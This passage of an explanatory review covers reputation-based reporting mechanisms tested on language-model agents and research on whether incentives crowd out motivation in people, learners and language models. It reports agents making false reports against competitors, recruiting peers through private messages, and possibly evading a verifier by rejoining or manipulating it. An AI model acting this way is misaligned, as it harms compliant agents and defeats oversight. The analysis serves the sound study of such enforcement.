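The other two mechanisms judge a reporter by its whole record. RepVote gives each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier has upheld and f the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3, as though it had already made two valid reports and one false one. When an agent reports a target, RepVote adds the reporter's reliability to the target's suspicion score. The verifier looks at the target only when this total reaches 2/3. Afterwards, the mechanism updates every contributing reporter's record and resets the suspicion score to zero. A single report from a new agent is therefore enough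 to trigger a check, but one from an agent with a poor record is not.

RepVote counts a false report no more heavily than a valid one, so an agent can pay for each lie with two accurate reports. EscRepVote closes this loophole by making every further false report cost more than the last:

reliability = (2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f))

The first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. The table below follows an agent that makes four valid reports and two false ones. This assumes that other agents report the same targets often enough for the verifier to check every report. The middle column shows a fixed penalty of 3 per false report, which Ye and Steinhardt analysed but did not include among the five mechanisms.

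| Report | RepVote | Fixed penalty of 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1: valid | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2: false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3: valid | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4: valid | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5: false | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 6: valid | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Under RepVote, the agent is back where it started and could repeat this indefinitely. Under EscRepVote, it would need 14 more valid reports, and no false ones, to return to 2/3. To end with a score of at least 2/3 after 300 reports, an agent can make up to 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under the fixed penalty and 9 under EscRepVote.

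The escalating penalty has a drawback that 15 rounds are too few to reveal. Rejected reports stay on the record permanently, and the verifier can't distinguish lies from honest mistakes. A conscientious reporter that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would have a score of 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. EscRepVote would eventually give almost no weight to any frequent reporter that sometimes makes mistakes. Letting old mistakes expire, as Mahmoud and colleagues' agents forgot old violations because of their limited memory, could avoid this, but it would also let dishonest agents recover.

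### How the five mechanisms compared

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each had removed as the rounds passed. They combined the two shares into a score that equals 1 when removal is random. If the shares rise in proportion, the score is their ratio, so a score of 2 means that a violator is twice as likely to be removed as a compliant agent. The first three columns below cover the agents trained on bad material, and the last gives each mechanism's worst result across all 12 combinations of environment and violator type.

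| Mechanism | Marketing | Chatbot | Fishery | Worst of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Backfire did best against agents explicitly told to misuse reports, reaching 6.83 in the chatbot environment, because those agents kept making false reports, which got them removed. But against the trained violators in the same environment, it removed compliant agents more readily than violators. In the marketing environment with agents told to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote removed similar shares of violators, but Backfire removed about twice the share of compliant agents. A platform that doesn't know what kind of violator to expect would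 do better with EscRepVote. It also needed less checking than Checked in 8 of the 12 combinations.

The exact ranking is less certain. When the researchers reran EscRepVote with four random starts instead of eight, its marketing score against trained violators rose from 2.76 to 3.40, a change larger than the gap between it and RepVote. The score measures how selective a mechanism is, not how many violators it catches. A mechanism that removed only 10 per cent of violators would still score about 5 if it removed 2 per cent of compliers. In some settings, EscRepVote removed violators more slowly than its rivals.

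The labels are also imperfect. A language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled which agents were violators, and its labels matched those of a more expensive judge for 81 to 89 per cent of agents. In most of the disagreements, GPT-5-mini had missed a violation, so some removals counted as errors may have been deserved.

More basically, these figures record which agents each mechanism removes, not whether the threat of removal makes any agent comply. The populations were also fixed. On a real platform, an agent that could register again under a new name would regain a reliability of 2/3, and so could evade enforcement by leaving and rejoining. Ye and Steinhardt's mathematical analysis covers one agent that lies at a constant rate, and they warn that adaptive or coordinated agents might still defeat the mechanism. They saw rare signs of coordination, with a few agents using private messages to recruit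 others to report a competitor or threatening to report it themselves. Their experiments did not consider that an agent could also write posts to manipulate the verifier, which is a very small model.

### Exploitation without resentment

A false report does the same damage as antisocial punishment, because both make compliance less safe, but the motives seem to differ. Some of the trained violators wrote in their reasoning that they were reporting an agent because its product competed with theirs. Such statements are weak evidence by themselves, but they fit the pattern of reports, since the same models mostly stopped lying in the fishery, where accurate reports served them better. An agent that resented the norm or its enforcers would have no reason to become honest there.

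Agents can exploit a rule in this way against their competitors without rejecting it in the human sense, and they may even benefit from the rule staying in force. A designer can address this by making false reports unprofitable, which a reliability score attempts to do. That would do little about the people in Nikiforakis's reshuffled groups, who paid to retaliate with little prospect of any return. If people retaliate because they attribute bad motives to the punisher, a more promising remedy is to show them that the punisher was enforcing a norm.

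These experiments gave language-model agents little opportunity to retaliate out of something like resentment, so they don't show that agents never do. Ye and Steinhardt's agents never learnt who had reported them, and those that were removed took no further part. Teo's agents may not even have known that anyone had punished them. In a fair test, an agent would know who had punished it and could retaliate, at a loss to itself, against a peer it would never meet again.

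## When do incentives weaken people's own motivation to comply?

People often follow a norm even when nobody would punish them for breaking it, because they enjoy the behavior it requires or think they ought to do it. If a fine or a bonus crowds out that motivation, compliance may fall below its original level, usually after the incentive stops and sometimes while it is still in force. Psychologists have found this repeatedly with enjoyable tasks such as drawing and solving puzzles. There is less evidence that fines weaken a sense of duty, and the best-known example may not involve any loss of motivation.

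### A model of crowding out

The deterrence condition compares the expected penalty with the gain from violating. Adding a term m for the person's own motivation, measured in the same units, gives

m + p × F > g

Suppose a person would gain 2 by breaking a norm, but her own motivation to keep it is worth 3, so she complies without enforcement. An authority then introduces a fine of 1 for every violation. The table shows what happens if the fine does not change her motivation, and what happens if it causes a lasting loss of motivation.

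| Her motivation once the fine exists | Motivation plus fine | After the fine ends | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Complies throughout |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Complies under the fine, then violates |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Violates even under the fine |

If her motivation falls to 1.5, an authority that compared only her behaviour before and during the fine would conclude that the fine had done no harm. The loss becomes visible when the fine ends, which is why psychologists usually measure motivation after withdrawing the incentive. To distinguish this loss from extinction, they also need to know how people behaved before the incentive, or how similar people behave without one.

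The effect of raising a fine depends on how the fine reduces motivation. Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, distinguish a loss that any incentive causes simply by existing from a loss that grows with the incentive's size. Suppose a person has 3 units of motivation to comply and would gain 2 units by violating the norm. If any fine at all removes 2.5 units of motivation, she has 0.5 left, and a fine above 1.5 restores her compliance. If instead each unit of the fine removes 2.5 units of motivation until none is left, she still complies when the fine is below about 0.67, violates when it is between 0.67 and 2, and complies again when it is above 2, whatever she feels about the norm. In both cases, a large enough fine secures compliance while it is in force, but the authority may have to keep it permanently.

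The model also implies that an incentive does the most damage among people who would have complied anyway. A person with no motivation of her own has none to lose, so a fine can only make her more likely to comply. The average effect depends on who is in the group, and an experiment that recruits only people who are already motivated will find more crowding out than a policy aimed at everyone would cause.

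### Rewards for enjoyable tasks

In 1971, the psychologist Edward Deci had students solve puzzles over three sessions with the Soma cube, a set of blocks that fit together into many shapes. In the second session, he paid half of them a dollar for each puzzle they solved. Every session included a break in which the students could do as they liked while experimenters secretly watched. On the day of the payments, the paid students spent more of the break on the puzzle than the unpaid students did. The next day, when nobody was paid, they spent less of it on the puzzle than the others.

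Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who had shown an interest in drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out during ordinary play and the researchers watched who used them. Children who had been promised the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 16.7 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18.1 per cent for those who had received it as a surprise. Since the surprised children had received the same certificate, the promise apparently reduced the children's interest in drawing.

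*When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a review of the psychological and economic literature, notes that both studies chose participants or tasks for which interest was already present. Deci used activities that his students already pursued with some persistence, and Lepper and colleagues kept only about half of the children, those who had shown the most interest. This was sensible for a first test, because researchers can't detect a loss of interest in people who have none, but it also made the effect as easy to find as possible.

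More than a hundred experiments followed, and psychologists have argued for decades about how to combine their results. Cameron and Pierce pooled 96 of them in 1994 and concluded that rewards did not generally reduce intrinsic motivation. They found a negative effect, which they called minimal, only when experimenters promised people a tangible reward just for doing a task. Deci, Koestner and Ryan then pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations. "Free choice" is what people did after the reward ended, and "reported interest" is what they said about the task.

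| What people received | Free choice | Reported interest |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| A reward for completing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| A reward for performing well | −0.28 | Not significant |
| Positive feedback, such as praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

An effect of −0.40 means that the average rewarded person did less of the task afterwards than about 66 per cent of unrewarded people. If rewards had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. This effect is moderate, and the effect on reported interest is small.

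Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed. One of their main complaints was that it averaged interesting tasks with dull ones, so gains on the dull tasks hid losses on the interesting ones. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied the same year in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues*. They analyzed the two kinds of task separately and found that rewards raised motivation for dull tasks but lowered it for interesting ones if the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance.

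The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that promising people a reward merely for doing something they already enjoy tends to make them do less of it later, and both find that praise helps. They disagree mainly about rewards for good performance, which Deci and colleagues still find harmful and Cameron and colleagues find harmless or beneficial. They also draw different practical conclusions from the same finding, since Cameron and Pierce thought the conditions under which rewards do harm were easy to avoid.

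Nearly all of these studies used simple tasks such as puzzles or drawing, often with young children, and measured how long people kept at them. Following a norm is usually different, because few people enjoy paying taxes or waiting their turn, and those who do these things without enforcement are more likely to be acting from duty than for pleasure. The results can suggest that incentives also weaken a sense of duty, but other studies are needed to show that they do.

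More recent work also casts doubt on how often rewards do harm while people are still receiving them. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2020) reviewed more than 100 tests of crowding out and ran their own field experiments. Paying people for an enjoyable task improved their performance. Taking away a payment they had come to expect could leave them performing worse than people who had never been paid. This matches the person in the model whose motivation falls to 1.5, although disappointment at losing the money could produce the same pattern.

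### The day-care fine

The best-known evidence about penalties comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa that closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children, but the contract set no penalty. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they dropped the fine without explanation.

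The table averages their weekly counts of late arrivals per centre.

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First four weeks of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled after the fine was introduced and stayed at that level when the fine ended. Chance in which centres were fined is unlikely to explain the increase. All six fined centres had more late arrivals at the end than at the beginning, and none of the other four did. Only one of the 210 ways to choose six centres out of ten picks exactly the six with the largest increases. However, two further centres dropped out because their records were incomplete, and the study took place in only one part of one city.

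The increase was also gradual. Late arrivals fell to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. This looks more like parents finding out what they could get away with than like parents who lost their sense of obligation as soon as the fine was announced, which would probably have caused a jump in the first week. Most parents still came on time. A centre with 34 children has about 170 pick-ups a week, so the share of late ones went from roughly 5 to 11 per cent.

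Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, describe the interpretation that made Gneezy and Rustichini's daycare study famous, in which the fine turned the extra care into a commodity and crowded out the parents' social motivations. Gneezy and Rustichini did propose this, but they gave equal weight to an account in which the parents are entirely selfish. In that account, parents did not at first know whether the owner would ignore frequent lateness or expel the child. They inferred from the fine that she was lenient and that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. Ending the fine didn't make her seem stricter, so they had no reason to return to their old behaviour.

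An example with some invented numbers illustrates how a fine could reduce deterrence in this way. Suppose a parent thinks that each late arrival carries a 2 per cent risk of losing the place, and that losing it would be as bad as losing a month's fee of 1,400 shekels. The expected cost of arriving late is then 28 shekels. If the fine convinces him that the owner will never expel anyone, that cost drops to the 10 shekels of the fine. The fine has lowered the penalty he expects, p × F, without changing his own motivation, so on this account the study is not an example of crowding out.

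Gneezy and Rustichini also mention that a late parent causes less trouble when others are late too, because the teacher has to stay anyway. Late arrivals at the fined centres rose from fewer than two a day to almost four. Once lateness was that common, each parent could reasonably think that being late made little difference, with or without a fine. This would explain why the effect lasted even if nobody's attitude had permanently changed.

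The duty-based interpretation needs more assumptions. It assumes that parents use a favour with restraint but buy a paid service freely, and that they regard a fine as a price. To explain the last four weeks, it also assumes that they still treat the extra care as a commodity after its price has fallen to zero. Gneezy and Rustichini admit that needing three norms to explain three facts isn't ideal, and conclude that their data cannot rule out either account.

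A study of municipal day-care centres in a French city found that, in its first year, a fine for late parents had the opposite result to the one in Haifa. The city had involved parents in preparing the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, not by its financial cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could still exclude children as a last resort. Any of these differences might explain the result. If parents act selfishly, the threat of exclusion matters because they could not conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen. The emphasis on staff matters if the problem in Haifa was that parents stopped thinking of lateness as an imposition.

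The two cases support the claim that a small, flat fine can increase violations when it replaces an unclear obligation. Day-care fines do not generally backfire, though people usually draw that broader conclusion from the Haifa study. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness.

### Control and peer enforcement

A laboratory experiment can remove much of the uncertainty about what people can infer from a penalty. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave one player 120 points and let her transfer any number of them to a second player, who received double that number. Before she decided, the second player could either leave her free or require a minimum transfer. A selfish first player would transfer nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if not, so the second player should always gain by requiring one.

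Most givers transferred less when the other player controlled them by requiring a minimum transfer. With a minimum of 10 points, they gave 23.0 on average if left free and 17.5 if controlled. With a minimum of 5, the average fell from 25.1 to 12.2. A minimum of 20 secured enough to offset most or all of what the givers held back, much as a large enough fine does in the model. Many who gave less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction of their freedom.

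This result has been only partly replicated. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the treatments with the lower minimums four times, with 476 subjects in all. Some people again gave less when controlled, but the losses were mostly smaller than in the original and usually not large enough to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The negative reaction to control therefore seems to be real, but the evidence that control generally leaves the controller worse off is much weaker.

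Incentives may also weaken people's willingness to enforce a norm on others. In *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, Fuster and Meier (2010) had people play a public goods game in which they could punish one another, with and without a monetary incentive to contribute. Subjects punished free-riders less harshly when the incentive was in place. The incentive made contributing cheaper but did not raise average contributions.

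The two effects can cancel out in the four-player game described earlier. Contributing a token costs a player 0.6 net. Suppose her peers punish her by 0.8 for each token she withholds, so that contributing leaves her 0.2 better off than withholding. If a sponsor then adds a bonus of 0.2 for each token contributed, that advantage doubles to 0.4, provided the punishment stays the same. But if her peers respond by cutting their punishment to 0.6, the advantage falls back to 0.2, and the bonus has not increased her incentive to contribute. If they cut it below 0.4, she is better off withholding.

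Fuster and Meier's subjects may have been less angry with free-riders once people were contributing for money. They may also have thought that enforcement was now the experimenter's job. Either way, an outside incentive can reduce the penalties that peers impose, even if each person's own wish to contribute stays just as strong. A survey about that wish alone would miss the change.

### Why motivation might fall

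Psychologists and economists have offered several explanations, which apply to different situations and lead to different predictions.

Deci and Ryan's cognitive evaluation theory assumes that people want to feel competent and in charge of what they do. A reward can lower their motivation by making them feel controlled, or raise it by showing them that they are good at something. The theory therefore predicts the most harm from rewards for taking part or finishing, less from rewards for doing well, and none from payments that don't depend on the task, such as a fee for turning up. The estimates in the 1999 meta-analysis follow this order, although the differences between rewards for taking part, finishing and doing well are modest. A weakness of the theory is that a reward can be controlling and informative at once. Unless researchers measure beforehand how people perceive a reward, they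 can explain almost any result by saying that one aspect outweighed the other.

Lepper and colleagues instead proposed overjustification, the idea that people partly infer their own motives from their circumstances, as an observer would. A child who is promised a certificate for drawing may conclude that she draws to get the certificate. Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment supports the general principle. They paid students either $1 or $20 to tell another student that a boring task was enjoyable, and those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable themselves, presumably because $1 was too little to explain what they had said. If people infer their motives this way, large, conspicuous rewards should weaken motivation more than small ones, and unexpected rewards should not weaken it at all. It is less clear that nursery-school children reason about their own motives in this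 way.

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003) argue that people learn something from being offered an incentive. An employer often knows more than a worker about how unpleasant a job is, and has more reason to offer a bonus if it is unpleasant. A worker who understands this will infer from a generous bonus that the job is unpleasant. She may also take close supervision as a sign that the employer doubts her. The bonus can still motivate her while it lasts, but she will be less willing to do the job without it.

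This account predicts that an incentive should do no harm if it conveys no new information, for instance because a fixed rule imposes it on everyone. Falk and Kosfeld tested something close to this by having the rules of the experiment, rather than the other player, set the minimum transfer. Givers then transferred more than they did when the other player had chosen the same minimum. The minimum restricted them equally in both cases, so the difference must have come from what givers inferred about the other player from the choice to impose it.

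Schmelz (2021) found a related pattern in a survey of almost 4,800 people in Germany. Respondents were less willing to accept some COVID-19 measures, such as vaccination, if the government made them compulsory than if they were voluntary, and the gap was larger among people who distrusted public institutions. The survey measured only what people said they would do, and someone who distrusts a government may dislike its orders for reasons unrelated to what the orders reveal.

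If an incentive instead turns a duty into a purchase, its presence should matter more than its size. An experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini fits this prediction. They paid students 60 shekels to answer 50 IQ-test questions and promised some of them an extra sum for each correct answer. Students who were promised nothing extra averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those promised a tenth of a shekel averaged 23.1, while those promised 1 or 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1. The model predicts this pattern if any payment removes a fixed amount of motivation and only a substantial payment makes up for it. Overjustification predicts more harm from larger sums, but this experiment can't refute it because it measured performance while the payment was still on offer.

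A survey about a nuclear waste site in Switzerland may be another case (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997). About 51 per cent of residents said they would accept the site in their community, but support fell to about 25 per cent when the researchers added an offer of compensation. The money may have made accepting the site seem like taking a bribe rather than doing something admirable for the country. Generous compensation could also suggest that the site was dangerous, as Bénabou and Tirole's account implies, though few respondents agreed with this when asked.

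An audience can also matter, because people earn some credit for giving blood or volunteering, and payment makes their motives look worse. Mellström and Johannesson (2008) offered Swedish students about $7 to become blood donors. Among women, the share who agreed fell from 52 to 30 per cent, but it returned to 53 per cent when they could pass the money to charity. Men did not react significantly to either offer. If people mainly care about how they look to others, a private payment should do less harm than a public one. However, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013) reviewed 19 incentives for actual blood donations in the field and found that 18 increased donations, so the finding does not mean that rewards deter donors in general.

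A simpler explanation may be that people are frustrated when a reward stops. *Reward induced decreased play effects* describes an experiment designed to test this with seven-year-olds. Some children drew for a promised reward and others drew without one. Half of each group then heard that they would get a reward at the end of free play, whatever they did. This second promise should prevent the drop in drawing if children avoid drawing because it reminds them of a reward they are no longer getting, but it should make little difference if they have concluded that they only draw for rewards. Frustration would also fit the gap in the 1999 meta-analysis between what people did and what they said, because someone can be annoyed about a lost reward and still find the task interesting.

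No single explanation covers all the evidence. The idea that a reward turns a duty into a purchase does not fit the nursery-school children, who had no duty to draw, and the idea that rewards reduce enjoyment does not fit Falk and Kosfeld's givers, who were not doing anything enjoyable. Bénabou and Tirole's account applies most widely, since it covers tasks, duties and relationships. The most direct test of any of these ideas is the comparison between a minimum chosen by another participant and one imposed by the experimenter. But that test concerns control by another person in a laboratory, and day-care fines or drawing prizes may not work the same way.

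### When incentives strengthen motivation

Cameron and Pierce's side of the dispute is mainly about these cases. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), which is sceptical of the general claim, lists two theories in which rewards can increase intrinsic motivation under some conditions. One is self-determination theory, which grew out of a narrower theory by Deci and Ryan. The other is Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron's general interest theory, in which the effect depends on what a reward conveys about the task, such as whether doing it well meets a need or shows competence.

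Praise is the clearest case of an incentive that strengthens motivation, with positive effects on both measures in the 1999 meta-analysis. Paying people for a dull task can also raise their interest, perhaps because they try it for long enough to become good at it. A field experiment at a technology company found that rewards for approved suggestions increased employees' participation and improved their ideas, with no sign of a loss in their own motivation. That result is encouraging because the employees were doing real work and the rewards depended on quality, a condition on which the two meta-analyses disagree.

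Incentives can apparently strengthen people's own motivation to keep a norm. Ireland introduced a levy of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags in 2002, after a publicity campaign. Convery, McDonnell and Ferreira (2007) report that use fell by around 90 per cent and that the levy was popular. Some commentators think it made carrying a plastic bag embarrassing. The fall in use does not prove this, since bringing a bag from home is easy and 15 cents may have been enough to make people do it. To show that the levy strengthened people's own motivation, the government would have had to abolish it and see whether shoppers went back to plastic.

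Most reports of success have the same problem. As in the model, people who comply under an incentive may have more motivation of their own than before, the same amount or much less, and their behaviour will look alike until the incentive ends.

### Designing incentives that do less harm

Each explanation suggests its own precautions.

| If motivation falls because | The enforcer should |
|---|---|
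| People feel controlled | Give reasons for the rule, leave some choice in how to comply, and praise good conduct instead of rewarding mere participation |
| People infer that they act for the reward | Keep rewards small and inconspicuous, or give them unannounced |
| The incentive reveals distrust or bad news | Apply the same rule to everyone from the start, so that it says nothing about any one person |
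| A duty becomes a purchase | Explain whom a violation harms, and avoid small flat fines that look like fees |
| Payment spoils people's reputation for good motives | Pay privately, or let people give the money away |
| People resent losing a reward | Avoid starting payments that cannot continue |

Some of this advice conflicts. The overjustification effect is a reason to keep rewards small, but the IQ experiment suggests that small payments are the worst kind. Unannounced rewards may protect motivation, but they can't persuade anyone to comply the first time because people don't yet know about them. If an enforcer gives people more freedom to choose, some may violate the norm. Which precaution matters most depends on why people were already complying.

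Fixed rules that exist from the beginning have the fewest drawbacks. They do not single anyone out as untrustworthy or replace an informal understanding that was already working. Gneezy and Rustichini mention that many American day-care centres announce at the start of the year a large late fee, proportional to the delay, and that few parents seem to be late, though the two researchers had not compared the figures. Such a rule also avoids the mistake of the Haifa centres, where parents could take the new fine as proof that nothing worse would follow.

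Where most people already comply, the safest choice may be to add no incentive, or to use one only for persistent violators. In the model, if nine people in ten keep a norm willingly, a fine can improve the conduct of only one, and it puts the motivation of the other nine at risk. When nine in ten violate the norm, a fine can improve more people's conduct and puts fewer people's motivation at risk.

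An enforcer who does not know which situation applies can find out by copying the design of the Haifa day-care study, applying the incentive to only some groups and later removing it. Four weeks of observation after the removal were enough in Haifa to show that lateness had not gone back down, but not whether people's motivation eventually recovers, so a longer period would be better.

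## Can incentives weaken an artificial agent's own motivation?

An ordinary reinforcement learner has no reason to comply less after a fine is removed than it did before the fine was introduced, because removing the fine restores its original objective. Language models are harder to predict because they learn from text by people, whose own motivation sometimes weakens in response to incentives. The main experiments on language models' motivation offer incentives without later withdrawing them, so they don't test whether compliance then falls below its original level.

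### Fixed and changing objectives

The learner in the earlier public goods game contributes everything because its built-in term of 0.7 per token kept outweighs the 0.6 it would gain by keeping each one. In this example, for ten rounds, a referee also fines it 0.2 per token kept. The table compares this learner with one whose built-in term is 0.5 and with one whose code lowers the term by 0.02 in every round with a fine.

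| Built-in term | Net gain from keeping a token before the fine | At the end of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Falls from 0.7 to 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The learner with a fixed intrinsic term eventually returns to its earlier behavior after the fine ends. If it contributed only because of the fine, its contributions fade, which is called extinction. The learner whose intrinsic term falls contributes before and during the fine and then stops, like the person in the crowding-out model whose motivation drops to 1.5. Crowding out in a reinforcement learner therefore requires an intrinsic term that depends on past incentives.

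A programmer can easily write such a term, but the experiment would then only confirm what the programmer wrote. It would be more informative if the dependence arose without being programmed. The agents built by Vinitsky and colleagues, for instance, get an intrinsic reward for punishing whatever a classifier has learnt that the group punishes. One suspected reason for their later decline was that the classifier ran out of violations to learn from. An outside fine that stopped the violations might have the same effect. Agents would then no longer punish violators when the fine ended, and compliance could fall below its original level. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test this.

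### When curiosity looks like crowding out

External and intrinsic rewards can also interfere with each other when an agent receives both at once. Because the agent maximises only their sum, a large curiosity bonus can draw it away from the externally rewarded task, and a large external reward can stop it from exploring. This differs from crowding out, which is a lasting fall in the intrinsic reward. If the intrinsic reward has a fixed formula that ignores the agent's history, the interference ends when the external reward is removed.

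A curiosity bonus, however, depends on the agent's history. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, and its nth visit to a room brings a bonus of 1/n. With no other reward, it would divide 20 visits equally between them. If it also receives a reward of 1 for each visit to room A, it goes there all 20 times. Once the reward stops, another visit to A brings a bonus of only 1/21, while a first visit to B brings 1, so the agent spends its next 20 visits in B. An agent that had never received the reward would have spent about half of those visits in A.

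Familiarity with room A caused this change, since an agent sent there 20 times without payment would avoid the room just as much. To separate this from an effect of payment, researchers would need a comparison group with the same experience but no payment.

### Switching off the incentive

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tested the effect of withdrawing incentives from simple learners. Two learners played one of three games while a separate "planning agent" added up to 3 points to each player's payoff or took up to 3 away. It set these amounts by predicting how they would change the players' next learning step. The players learnt to cooperate in all three games, although they failed to cooperate in any without the planning agent. The researchers then turned the planning agent off.

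| Game | Both cooperate | Defect against a cooperator | Cooperate against a defector | Both defect | After the incentive ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Defection returned |
| Chicken | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | Defection returned |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Cooperation lasted |

The payoffs explain the difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always gains 1, so cooperation dies out without the incentive. In the stag hunt, cooperating has the higher payoff as long as the other player cooperates more than half the time. A temporary incentive can get both players to cooperate more often than that, and afterwards neither gains by defecting. Their lasting cooperation could be mistaken for internalisation, but they are still maximising the same payoffs as before.

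The amount of reward and punishment the planning agent gives out is a poor guide to whether the incentive is still needed. The agent first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once defection had become the rarer act and so required fewer responses. As defection became rarer still, the total it gave out fell towards zero. But defection returned in the prisoner's dilemma when the scheme ended, because the players had still been responding to the threat of punishment.

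Extinction can also be slow. Baumann and colleagues gave each learner a single parameter θ, which set its probability of cooperating:

P = e^θ ÷ (1 + e^θ)

A learner that follows the exact gradient of its payoff changes θ at each step in proportion to P × (1 − P), which is tiny when P is close to 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates 99 per cent of the time needs about eight times as many steps to fall to 50 per cent as one that cooperates 90 per cent of the time. If researchers stop watching too soon, they could mistake slow extinction for a lasting change in motivation.

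### Stated motivation in language models

A language model in use has no explicit reward term to inspect, so researchers have to rely on what it does and what it reports. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 1 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, which ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion. The models then attempted the tasks and rated how motivated they had been. In separate runs, the researchers put one of ten short texts before the task, such as a promise of $1,000 for completing it, a threat of punishment or a statement of purpose.

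| Model | Before the task, no incentive | Before, with money | After the task, no incentive | After, with money | After, with purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 81.1 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 88.9 (doubtful) | 85.0 (doubtful) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6 | 69.1 | 67.0 | 54.1 | 79.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.0 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.4 | 84.4 | 83.1 | 88.4 | 88.7 |

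Money raised the score before the task in every model. In Mistral and especially Llama, it lowered the score afterwards, while a statement of purpose raised both scores. This looks like the finding that payment can reduce people's interest in a task. But money left GPT-4o's later score unchanged and raised Gemini's. The GPT-4o Mini results are inconclusive because the published scores before and after the task are identical to three decimal places under all ten texts, which is probably a mistake in the table.

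The fall may also have a simpler explanation. The question after the task asked the model to judge its motivation "based on your answer", so a model that had written a weaker answer might give a lower score. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the effort in Llama's and Mistral's answers lower when the models had been promised money, and rated Gemini's higher. All three models' later motivation scores moved in the same direction as their effort ratings. The results for the threat of punishment also fit this explanation. The threat raised Llama's score from 67.6 to 85.3 before the task, but its answers became much worse and its later score was only 43.3. The explanation is incomplete, though, because giving the models a purpose raised their later scores without a significant change in effort.

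More importantly, nobody gave these models an incentive and then took it away. Nahum and colleagues compared separate runs with and without a promise, and each run involved a single task. The closest they came to testing lasting motivation was asking how motivated the model would be to do a similar task next. They asked this only in runs without any incentive, so they can't say whether money would have lowered the motivation the models reported.

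It is also unclear what the scores measure. They were consistent when the researchers asked twice, with an average correlation of 0.88, and models tended to choose tasks they had rated higher. But the scores also correlated at 0.47 with people's guesses about how motivated a typical person would be. For example, the models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which people expected of humans but not of language models. The scores may partly reproduce how people write about motivation. If so, a lower score after payment could also come from human writing.

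### Incentives that do not change effort

When Nahum and colleagues attached the $1,000 promise to one of two tasks, the models chose that task 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent without the promise. But the promise didn't improve their answers, which the judge rated slightly lower overall in all five models.

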